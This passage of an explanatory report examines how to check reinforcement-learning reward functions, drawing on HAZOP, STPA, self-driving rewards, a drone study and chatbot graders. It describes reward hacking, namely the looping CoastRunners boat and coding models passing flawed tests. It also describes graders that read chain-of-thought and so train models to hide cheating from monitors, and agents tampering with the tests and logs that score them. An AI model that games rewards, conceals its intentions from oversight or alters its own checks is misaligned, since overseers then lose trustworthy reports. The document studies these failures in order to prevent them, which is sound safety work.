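OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, then removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress them. Setting a faulty term's weight to 0 is therefore only part of the repair. The action column should also list any models and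 datasets the term has already influenced.

The evidence for the cause is good but not conclusive. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward, the kind of experiment mutation testing would require. It says only that the evidence suggests the behavior spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

### Graders that also read the reasoning

"As well as" can also apply to a term's input. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

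In training, a second language model, the grader, often scores the result. The grader is supposed to see the answer and actions but not the reasoning. If it also sees the reasoning, the model being trained can earn a higher reward by changing what it writes there. In an example with invented numbers, honest work succeeds 60% of the time, cheating always produces an answer that looks right, and the grader gives 0 if it reads an admission of cheating.

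| Behaviour | Grader reads only the answer | Grader also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheat and mention it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheat without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

Cheating increases the reward in both columns. In the first, the model gains nothing by hiding it, so a monitor that reads the reasoning might catch it. In the second, the model gets the most reward by cheating without revealing it in the reasoning. The extra input therefore teaches the model to remove the evidence, even though it looks like a stricter check.

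Both companies made this mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. The reward process had also used the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. For Opus 4, a HAZOP team would therefore have had no clear design intent to compare with the code.

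The post praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same mistake. The company had built a tool to scan for such errors automatically and had run it on past training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of trajectories (records of single attempts at a task).

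### Was there any harm?

OpenAI found no clear damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the company's measure of how well monitors can read a model stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in that measure, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis but described a harm that these tests could miss. Suppose the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the score only for those. They would make up 0.1% of 1.5%, or 1.5 in every 100,000 trajectories. The average score would hardly move, yet in a very large training run the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI staff thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer estimated about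 a 3% chance that the error had suppressed such admissions.

The consequences in Anthropic's case are also uncertain. One of the Redwood authors guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but attributes this mainly to other parts of their training. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring the reasoning. Its main concern is that Anthropic repeated the error, because similar lapses could be far more serious with more capable models.

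### Sampling the grader's input

Someone applying "as well as" to a grader's input would almost certainly have asked whether it included the reasoning. The answer would probably have been no, because the design excluded it. Apart from Opus 4, these cases were faults in the code, so the team would have had to check what the graders actually received to find them.

Redwood Research speculates that reading 100 random samples of the exact grader input would probably have exposed the 8% error. If a share $q$ of the samples is affected, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ samples is

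$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

This gives the following results for the three errors of known size.

| Error | Share affected | Chance of finding it in 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | Below 0.01% | Below 1% | About 30,000 or more |

The calculation assumes that the samples are random and that the reader recognises the error. Redwood adds that the reader must know the reasoning should not be there, and that representative samples may be hard to get before the first training run.

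For rarer errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the score changes by more than its usual random variation. It guesses that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors would have taken one person a couple of weeks. These are outsiders' estimates, made after the errors were known. The same kind of test works for the other two cases, where an engineer could replace "goblin" with a neutral word, or add a compliment to an answer, and see whether the score changes.

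### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

OpenAI published initial guidelines on this subject on September 28, 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run. One of the practices is to prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI says it has since introduced safety cases as a process.

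Another guideline is to tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. This is harder if the graders cannot read the model's reasoning, because an attempt that is obvious there may be almost invisible in the model's actions. The penalty would then miss some attempts. A separate monitor can read the reasoning without affecting the reward, but developers still have to decide what to do when it finds cheating. Redwood Research warns that if they keep changing the training until the monitor finds nothing, they may just favour cheating that the monitor misses.

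Training can still affect a model's reasoning when the grader's input is restricted. Redwood Research points out that rewarding a model's outputs can change how it reasons, even if the grader never reads the reasoning. A new model can also inherit unreliable reasoning by training on an older model's outputs, much as GPT-5.5's training data contained mentions of goblins.

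## Published self-driving rewards and a drone: what other checking methods find

Engineers can also check a reward without guide words. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues calculated the returns of whole trips under published self-driving rewards. Seven of the nine rewards they could test gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway than to one that stayed parked. In RL-STPA, which Senczyszyn and colleagues tried on a simulated drone, engineers start from the accidents they want to prevent and look for actions that could cause them.

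### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail. For nine of the ten, they had to ask the papers' authors for missing information. They proposed eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the last four is only a warning. The last column of the table is original analysis.

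| Check | Problem it looks for | Result for the driving papers | Guide word that could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the eight studied in detail discussed a guarantee | As well as |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards | Less, if the team compares returns |
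| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts too many crashes | All 9 rewards | Less, if the team compares returns |
| Loopholes | A trained agent has a bad habit that the reward encourages | A racing car kept to the middle of the track | As well as |
| Missing outcomes | No term measures something that matters | No count | No node to apply one to |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count | As well as |
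| Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process | No direct match |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor or the rules for ending an episode | 9 of 10 papers | No direct match |

One of the shaped rewards penalised changing lanes, which probably seemed sensible but also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Redundancy is harder to spot when checking terms one at a time. For example, penalties for collisions and for repair costs would both count the damage to the car, but each looks reasonable on its own.

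### A crash or a parked car

The second check compares two trips that people would agree on how to rank. Knox and colleagues chose a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. In Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the crashing car gets 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for the crash, so its return is 3, compared with 0 for the parked car.

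The next table gives the returns for the nine published rewards. Knox and colleagues had to assume some details, such as a trip of 1 km where a paper gave no length, and they ignored discounting.

| Driving task | Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a crowd | About 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Across an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
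| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town, CARLA simulator's own reward | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, CIRL driving agent | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town, with a separate motion planner | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Town, with a set target speed | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | None | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

The paper misprints the first crash return as −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The corrected value, −2,342, matches the paper's later results.

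Only the first two rewards rank the parked car above the crash. The other seven get this order wrong, but all nine rank arriving above crashing, so a car that can avoid a crash without losing reward will do so. The wrong order matters when the car cannot drive safely enough, or when driving safely means giving up some other reward.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward can rank all three outcomes correctly and still lead to too much risk. In another of Knox's examples, arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 9 − 5 = 4 per trip, so driving scores higher than parking.

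The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and parking have the same return. Let $c$ be the share of trips that end in a crash:

$$G_{\text{park}} = (1-c)\,G_{\text{arrive}} + c\,G_{\text{crash}}
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
c = \frac{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{park}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. A step lasts 0.2 seconds, and Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds.

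- **Arrive:** 20 steps cost 0.2, so the return is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- **Crash halfway:** 10 steps cost 0.1, so the return is −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
- **Stay parked:** the episode ends after 20 seconds, or 100 steps, so the return is −1.

The acceptable crash rate is therefore (0.8 + 1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 1.8 / 10.9, or about 16.5%. That is about 5.06 successful crossings per crash. Adding the half crossing before the crash gives 5.56 crossings of about 20 metres each, so a collision about every 110 metres is acceptable under this reward.

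The result depends on the time limit as well as the penalties. The same paper allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the car's view was blocked. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, parking now has a return of −3, and the acceptable crash rate rises to 3.8 / 10.9, or 35%. The acceptable risk is therefore twice as high where the car can see less, even though the collision term is unchanged.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-recorded collisions. None of the nine rewards requires a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though the one for a racing game was not meant to meet real-world standards. The strictest reward, for driving through a crowd, allows a collision every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the estimated rate for the drunk teenager.

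Matching that teenager would mean one collision in about 2,000 km, or 100,000 crossings of the intersection. With the other terms unchanged, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. Knox warns that clipping can undo such a penalty. A limit of 10, like the simulator's default in the delivery-vehicle case, would reduce it to 10.

A very large crash penalty can also stop an agent from learning to drive, because an untrained agent crashes so often that it gets the most reward by not moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its full value as the agent improves. Raising it gradually is a deliberate "late" deviation, so the team has to check that the penalty reaches its full value.

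The small delivery robot's reward also does poorly on this check. Without the detour, the robot would choose the crowded doorway over standing still at any collision rate below 16%. With the detour available, the limit falls to 5%. The limit therefore depends on the agent's other options, so a team should calculate it against the best safe alternative as well as against doing nothing.

### Flaws in one term and flaws in a whole trip

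Some of these flaws are visible in a single term. Knox and colleagues describe the CARLA reward as giving 1 per metre of progress and subtracting 0.00002 for total damage to the car. Wrecking the car therefore lowers the reward only as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. Anyone who applied "less" to that weight and compared the units would probably notice the mismatch. The weight may have been chosen for damage measured on a much larger scale.

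CIRL's penalty is harder to judge from the formula, which subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle and adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour. The car receives the speed reward ten times a second, so at 60 km/h the penalty cancels the reward from less than 0.2 seconds of driving. Driving half a kilometre earns 18,000. The penalty looks large only beside the reward for a single step, which is typically 60. A team that applied the guide word "less" would have asked whether 100 was too small, and would have needed the return for a whole trip to answer.

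The trip calculation also shows a problem with the speed reward that Knox and colleagues do not report. One kilometre takes 600 steps at 60 km/h and 1,200 steps at 30 km/h, but earns 36,000 in both cases. Without discounting, the term therefore rewards distance rather than speed, a deviation that fits the guide word "other than". Arriving ends the episode and adds nothing, so a car that kept driving at 60 km/h for the full six minutes would collect 216,000, six times as much as one that arrived after one kilometre. The progress reward does not prevent this, although CIRL's penalty for steering against navigation commands may.

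Another flaw appears only when someone compares several trips. Suppose a trip's total reward equals the proportion of the route completed. One taxi always stops halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both have an average return of 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Each step's reward correctly measures progress, but it is a mistake to assume that half a journey is worth half as much as a whole one.

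Comparing trips is also limited by which trips the team thinks of. The guide word "part of" would reveal that the delivery robot has no collision sensor at the back, but comparing a standard pair such as "crash" and "park" would not.

### Tuning until the agent looks right

Knox reports a survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, adjusted the reward and tried again. Knox also reports that the reward that works best in one training set-up can do worse than other rewards in a different set-up. Retuning may therefore adapt the reward to a particular algorithm without making it a better measure of what the designer wants.

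A HAZOP team that trains agents on deviations could develop the same habit. Knox and colleagues accept changes to a reward when the designer has learned something about the task from an agent's behaviour. For example, if the delivery robot reverses into people, the team should make the collision term count rear impacts. Raising the energy weight until the robot stops reversing would hide the problem and leave those impacts uncounted.

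Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would give each weight a meaning outside the training run. The U.S. Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip were worth $20 and death were the only cost, the acceptable risk would be about one death in 580,000 trips. Other outcomes, such as a frightened passenger, are harder to price. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), published three years after the first version of Knox and colleagues' paper, still found that driving researchers gave too little attention to reward design.

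### Starting from losses: RL-STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins with losses, such as an injury or a failed mission, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, look for unsafe control actions, and work out why each could occur. In *STPA Primer*, Leveson (2013) says STPA has the same goal as any other hazard analysis. But STPA is based on a different theory of accidents, in which they result from inadequate control and can happen even when every component works as designed.

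A neural network has no internal diagram of this kind, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the drone's mission into phases instead. They trained one policy on the whole mission for 20 million steps, then tested it separately on take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. (The similarly named *STPA-RL* (2024) does something different: it trains an agent to search for accident scenarios in a conventional system.)

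For obstacle avoidance, the team wrote one unsafe action for each of STPA's four standard categories. The guide words are added here.

| STPA category | Unsafe action | Closest guide word |
|---|---|---|
| Action not provided | The drone does not avoid an obstacle | None |
| Action provided | It takes avoiding action when nothing is there | As well as |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It reacts too late | Late |
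| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It does not turn away strongly enough | Less |

The team later saw the drone react both too strongly and too weakly in wind. They recorded both under the fourth row, which describes only a weak reaction. Applying the guide word "more" would have added a separate row for the strong reaction.

The next step is perturbation testing, in which engineers vary the conditions to see when the policy fails. The method covers sensor noise, delayed motors, fog and moving obstacles, among other things. The published results are for wind and extra trees during obstacle avoidance, with 20 runs for each condition, and none are for landing.

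| Obstacle | Wind (metres per second) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 20 of 20 |
| One tree | 2.25 | 20 of 20 |
| One tree | 4.5 | 19 of 20 |
| One tree | 9 | 11 of 20 |
| One tree | 18 | 8 of 20 |
| Three trees | 0 | 18 of 20 |

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if obstacles resemble those in training. Twenty runs are too few to support that conclusion, because with one failure in 20, the true failure rate could easily be 15% or more. The drone also came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres in calm air, even though all 20 calm-air runs counted as successes.

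### Returning a hazard to the reward

In the last step, the team used the findings to change the drone's training. They added stages with increasingly strong wind, each lasting 3 million steps, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They have not published results from the retrained drone, so it is unknown whether either change helped.

The two changes address different problems. The drone had not practised enough in wind, which is a fault in the training setup, while keeping too little distance may be a fault in the reward. The team can't tell from a failed perturbation test alone which kind of fault caused the failure, so they have to find out before changing a weight.

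The new penalty also needs a review. To score the drone's obstacle avoidance, the team used this formula, in which $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $d_{\min}$ is the required minimum:

$$-5\,\frac{d_{\min} - d}{d_{\min}}$$

The score is −5 at contact, where $d$ is 0, and rises to 0 at the minimum distance. Beyond that, it is positive, and with a minimum of 0.25 metres, a drone 2.5 metres from the tree would get +45 on every step. The formula presumably applies only inside the minimum distance, but the paper does not state that condition. If an engineer copied the formula into the reward without the condition, the drone could earn more by hovering far from the trees than by delivering its package. An engineer can find this problem in a few minutes by applying the guide word "more" to the condition, whereas RL-STPA would reveal it only after someone had trained another drone.

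### The argument between HAZOP and STPA

Supporters of STPA argue that reviewing a system part by part overlooks hazards that arise from interactions. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, says in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that STPA may be better than traditional methods at spotting dangerous interactions, including those that occur when nothing has failed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) presents STPA as a way to fill gaps left by HAZOP and other methods. It cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a system. If Google had known about these defects earlier, it would probably have had at least four fewer major incidents. The pilot is good evidence that STPA is useful, but it does not show that a HAZOP would have found less.

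Qi and colleagues, however, who developed the HILLS method for the underwater vehicle, favour HAZOP because they find it easier to conduct and clearer to communicate. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends STPA to cover the development of machine-learning components. The extended version found more hazards than ordinary STPA but was more complex and took longer.

Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) compared STPA and HAZOP directly in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*. Three researchers applied STPA and two others applied HAZOP to the same driverless vehicles, which carry containers through a port among trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. The two analyses took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios. The comparison is based on the participants' impressions, and the paper does not count the hazards each team found. The teams also exchanged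 some ideas at the start, which may have made their results more alike.

The methods still differed in two ways that matter for rewards. STPA required a much deeper understanding of the method, while newcomers to HAZOP quickly grasped the idea of a deviation. But HAZOP assumes that a system is safe if it works as intended, so it does not help a team find flaws in the intention. Most of the self-driving rewards had that kind of flaw, since code that followed the formula perfectly could still give a crash a higher reward than a parked car. Looking for gaps as well as faults reduces this weakness, but the table still has no cell for a missing term.

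STPA starts from losses, which helps an analyst find missing reward terms. An analyst of the York delivery vehicle would have listed "the goods do not arrive" as a loss and could have traced it to an empty battery, even if the reward had no energy term. However, an analyst who stopped at the vehicle's actions might never check the sign of the collision penalty.

Heikkilä and colleagues consider STPA complementary to HAZOP and possibly able to replace it, but call for more research to settle the question. They also note that the official STPA handbook cites no study for its claim that the method has always found everything traditional methods found and more. Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, judges the four methods on an automatic braking system by how readily engineers could accept and use them, and also discusses combining them.

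The developers of the mammography robot did combine two methods, applying SHARD, a HAZOP variant, to technical and procedural deviations and STPA to unsafe actions arising from the user's interaction with the robot. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state rather than from broken components. This supports the argument that interactions matter, but SHARD's guide words include "early" and "late", so a guide-word study could also find timing hazards.

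## What the guide words miss: a boat race, coding tests and the record of industrial HAZOPs

A team can apply every guide word to a reward and still overlook a serious problem. It may miss behaviour that exploits a term working exactly as written, a requirement that no term covers, or two deviations that are harmful only in combination. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a sound reward, interfere with its own scoring, or train on a reward model that has no terms to examine. The much longer record of industrial HAZOPs suggests that a HAZOP would miss a good deal of what goes wrong in a plant.

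### A boat that did not finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and used the game in an internal benchmark.

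The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

The rows below show what applying the guide words to the target term might have produced. They are original analysis, written with knowledge of the result.

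| Parameter | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Other than: targets hit take the place of progress | The boat scores without finishing |
| Condition | More: a target pays again each time it reappears | The boat returns to targets it has already hit |
| Function | Part of: hitting a target pays, but going backwards costs nothing | The boat can turn round freely |

A careful team could have written all three rows, and together they describe the loop in outline. They don't show whether circling scores higher than racing, which depends on the layout of the course and the timing of the targets. Suppose the course has 60 targets worth one point each, and a good player hits them all in 120 seconds. A boat that circles among $m$ targets, each of which reappears every $\tau$ seconds, scores faster than the racing boat if

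$$\frac{m}{\tau} > \frac{60}{120}$$

With three targets, circling and racing score the same if the targets reappear every 6 seconds. If they reappear every 5 seconds, the circling boat scores 72 points in 120 seconds, 20% more than the racing boat. If they take 7 seconds, it completes 17 circles and scores only 51. But the race ends when a boat finishes, and a boat that never finishes can keep scoring. If the game lasts 180 seconds, even the 7-second loop scores 75 points.

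This calculation is easy once someone has noticed the lagoon. The agent could find it without anyone at OpenAI noticing it first, because the agent tried many ways of steering and training reinforced the ones that scored well. The earlier advice to look for the situation with the most reward per step would have helped a team, but the team would still have had to search the map.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. A potential-based shaping reward would also penalise lost progress, so a full circle would add no net reward if there were no discounting.

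OpenAI suggested three other remedies. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish. People could rate whole episodes, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. The agent could also infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, although it might then copy their small penalty for leaving the road into a setting where doing so is dangerous. Rating episodes seems the most useful for a HAZOP team, because anyone who watched one race would have seen that the boat was on fire and making no progress.

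### Programs that pass the tests

Language models that write code can exploit a reward in much the same way. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained on flawed tests ended up passing 86% of those tests but only 12% of the complete ones. If both figures describe the same programs, at least 74% of them passed the flawed tests without solving the problem.

In the notation for reward terms, $x$ is the set of test results and $f$ is 1 if the program passes. The guide word "part of" produces the row "the tests cover only some inputs", which is true of almost every test set. The row doesn't distinguish a program with an ordinary mistake from one that exploits the tests.

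The two need different safeguards. A program that gives the right answer for 90% of inputs has a 35% chance of passing ten random tests and only a 0.5% chance of passing 50, so adding tests soon exposes it. But a program that stores the expected answers passes any number of tests if its author has seen them all. To catch it, the team needs inputs the model could not have prepared for, such as new ones for each attempt.

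Wang and colleagues observe that developers often assume such rewards are hard to exploit because a program calculates them. A test is objective, but it checks only the outcome, not how the model reached it.

The team can't fully complete the consequence column for either the boat or the coding model until somebody trains an agent. Until then, it can write down the suspected weakness and choose a measure that isn't part of the reward, such as race finishes or a separate set of tests, then record that measure and the reward throughout training. In the coding experiment, an engineer who plotted the score on the complete tests beside the reward could have stopped the run when the two diverged.

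### Requirements without a term

The 2001 edition of the IEC's HAZOP standard lists five limitations of the method. One is that a study considers only the parts shown in the design representation, meaning the drawings or documents in front of the team. A study of a reward formula has the same limitation, as the delivery vehicle's missing energy term showed.

According to the standard, a design representation consists of the system requirements and a description of the design. A reward formula is only a description of the design, so a team that reviews nothing else omits the requirements. The table of requirements suggested for the delivery vehicle would supply them.

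That table cannot cover requirements that nobody has written down. Under the standard, verifying the design intent is outside the scope of a HAZOP, although the study leader should make sure the intent is complete enough for the study to proceed. According to the standard, documented intents usually cover normal operation and rarely mention abnormal conditions, and designers should also identify undesirable behaviour and foreseeable misuse. For the small delivery robot, the designer might list driving backwards, blocking a doorway, and parking where people in wheelchairs cannot get past. The designer could draw up this list by starting from losses, as analysts do in STPA.

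### Deviations that do harm only together

A pass over the delivery vehicle's three reward terms has 84 prompts, each describing a single deviation. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{84 \times 83}{2} = 3{,}486$$

Some of these pairs apply two guide words to the same parameter, which is often impossible. A weight can't be both too large and too small, for example. Excluding those pairs leaves 3,234. At five minutes each, reviewing the single deviations would take seven hours, and reviewing the remaining pairs would take about 270 hours.

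*Automation for HAZOP study*, a review by Elhosary and Moselhi (2024), lists the focus on single events among HAZOP's known limitations. *Requirements For Improved PHA Methods* says more broadly that current methods of process hazard analysis have difficulty with multiple failures.

The small delivery robot shows how two harmless changes can combine. Its collision weight is normally 100 and its energy weight 0.01.

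| Collision weight | Energy weight | Doorway | Detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 | Detour |
| 60 | 0.01 | 10 | 11 | Detour |
| 100 | 0.013 | 4.8 | 8.3 | Detour |
| 60 | 0.013 | 8.8 | 8.3 | Doorway |

A team that tested each change separately would approve both, and the robot would then drive through the crowd. But the team doesn't need to try every pair of weights. The doorway's return is $20 - 400w_e - 0.1w_c$ and the detour's is $20 - 900w_e$, so the detour is better when

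$$w_c > 5{,}000\,w_e$$

This inequality covers every combination of the two weights. With an energy weight of 0.013, the collision weight has to be above 65, so 60 is too low. The worksheet should therefore give the limit as a relation between the weights, because "keep the collision weight above 50" becomes wrong when somebody changes the energy weight.

Many dangerous combinations also have a common cause. In OpenAI's 2019 bug, a single reorganisation of the code affected the signs of two terms. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies*, a note from a process-safety consultancy, lists multiple and compound deviations among the method's problems. For events that affect several parts of a plant, such as a flood or a power cut, Primatech recommends a "global node" that represents the whole process. A reward team could set up a similar node for everything that two or more terms share,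 such as a configuration file, a camera, a limit on the total reward or the discount factor. There are far fewer shared items to check than pairs of deviations.

Independent faults are harder to handle. The IEC recommends following a HAZOP with a fault tree when the team wants to study several deviations at once. The team would start from an outcome such as "the robot hits people and nobody notices", which requires one fault in the collision term and another in the tests. The team then only has to consider combinations of faults that lead to that outcome, but it will miss any outcome it did not think to start from.

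### A sound reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also misbehave when the reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game that rewards it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. It still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, so it had kept its skills but was using them to reach the wrong place.

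Applying the guide words to this reward reveals no fault, because the designer wanted the agent to reach the coin and the term rewards exactly that. Comparing returns does not help either.

| What the agent learned | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Go to the end of the level | 10 | 0, unless it touches the coin on the way |

The two goals earn the same reward in every training level, so the reward doesn't favour the right one. If the designer moves the coin in one training level out of 50, going to the coin earns an average of 10 and going to the end earns about 9.8, so the reward slightly favours the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels.

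The best reply is therefore to treat the training levels as a separate node. For each reward term, the team can ask what else was always true when the agent received the reward. If every recipient in the delivery robot's training maps stood beside a lift, the robot may have learned to go to lifts. The team can then move some of the recipients and test the trained robot on maps where the recipient and the lift are in different directions. The team can't vary everything, though, and may never notice some coincidences.

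Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the concepts closely related to reward hacking, but the two call for different methods of detection. The CoastRunners agent scored highly while doing the wrong thing, so a team would need a separate measure to notice the failure. The CoinRun agent's score falls as soon as the coin moves, which a team can notice if it keeps calculating the reward after training ends.

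### An agent that acts on the scoring process

Writing a reward as $g\,w\,f(x)$ assumes that the agent can influence only what happens in its surroundings, and not the weight, the function or the condition. That is true of a boat in a simple video game, but it may not be true of a language model that can run programs and edit files on the computer that calculates its score. Wang and colleagues call it environment-level exploitation when a model changes the tools, logs, tests or observations used to judge it.

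The basic guide words describe some effects of such interference. For example, a test that always passes is "none" applied to the input, since the result no longer carries information about the program. But a team normally looks for causes such as a loose cable or a programmer's mistake, and may not consider the agent. The word "perturbed", which Qi and colleagues introduced for outside attackers, comes closer to describing this interference if the team extends it to the agent.

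It would help if the team also noted on the worksheet whether the agent could change each of the four parameters by any action other than doing the task. The agent should not need to change the weight, function or condition, so engineers can keep them in a separate process that the agent cannot write to. They can also recalculate the score from an independent record and investigate any difference.

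The input cannot be isolated from the agent in the same way, because the agent must be able to influence it. The delivery robot is supposed to lower its collision count by avoiding people, but it can also do so by driving so that contacts happen where there is no sensor. Only a second source, such as a corridor camera or reports from the people, can show which of these happened.

### Reward models without terms

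Instead of a formula, chatbot developers often use a learned reward model, a neural network that predicts people's preferences, as OpenAI did in 2019. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Wang and colleagues describe as standard for this purpose, the probability that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The network produces a single score, $r$, for each answer. A difference of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 to an 88% chance. The network may have learned to give higher scores for accuracy, politeness and length, but none of these has a weight that an engineer can read or change.

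A HAZOP team can still study the parts around the network. It can ask whether the score has the right sign, whether the network receives text it should not, and whether the people who compared the answers resemble the people who will use the system. To find out what the network has learned, the team can vary one feature of an answer and see how the score changes, as suggested for compliments and goblins. This test works only for features somebody thinks to vary.

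Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to compression. A single score stands for many qualities, so very different answers can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may score equally, and the reward then gives a model no incentive to write the proof if fabrication is easier. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* concludes that a proxy must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise, and that learned rewards may work better as training aids than as targets. That conclusion rests on a strict definition of a safe proxy, as the paper acknowledges, and limited optimisation might be less dangerous.

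A written rubric restores some of the missing structure. The developer lists criteria, a grader (usually another language model) judges each one, and the reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_j w_j\,c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The team again has nodes, along with weights it can compare. Suppose a rubric for medical questions has ten criteria worth one point each, of which two concern accuracy and eight concern tone, layout and completeness. A polished but wrong answer scores 8, while a brief, correct answer that meets half of the other criteria scores only 2 + 4 = 6. Applying "less" to the accuracy weight reveals the problem. The correct answer wins once each accuracy criterion is worth more than two points.

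Each $c_j$ is still a neural network's judgement, so the rubric does not make the functions any more transparent. Wang and colleagues include rubric grading among the settings in which a model may learn to exploit its grader's biases. If the same grader judges all ten criteria and is biased by a confident tone, several scores can be wrong at once. The grader therefore belongs in the global node. A rubric also brings back the problem of missing terms, since an answer can be dangerous in a way that none of the ten criteria covers.

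The team can thus examine the rubric's criteria and weights with guide words, but has to test the grader on examples with known answers. Much the same would be true of the delivery vehicle's formula if a person judged by eye whether the vehicle had entered an unsafe zone.

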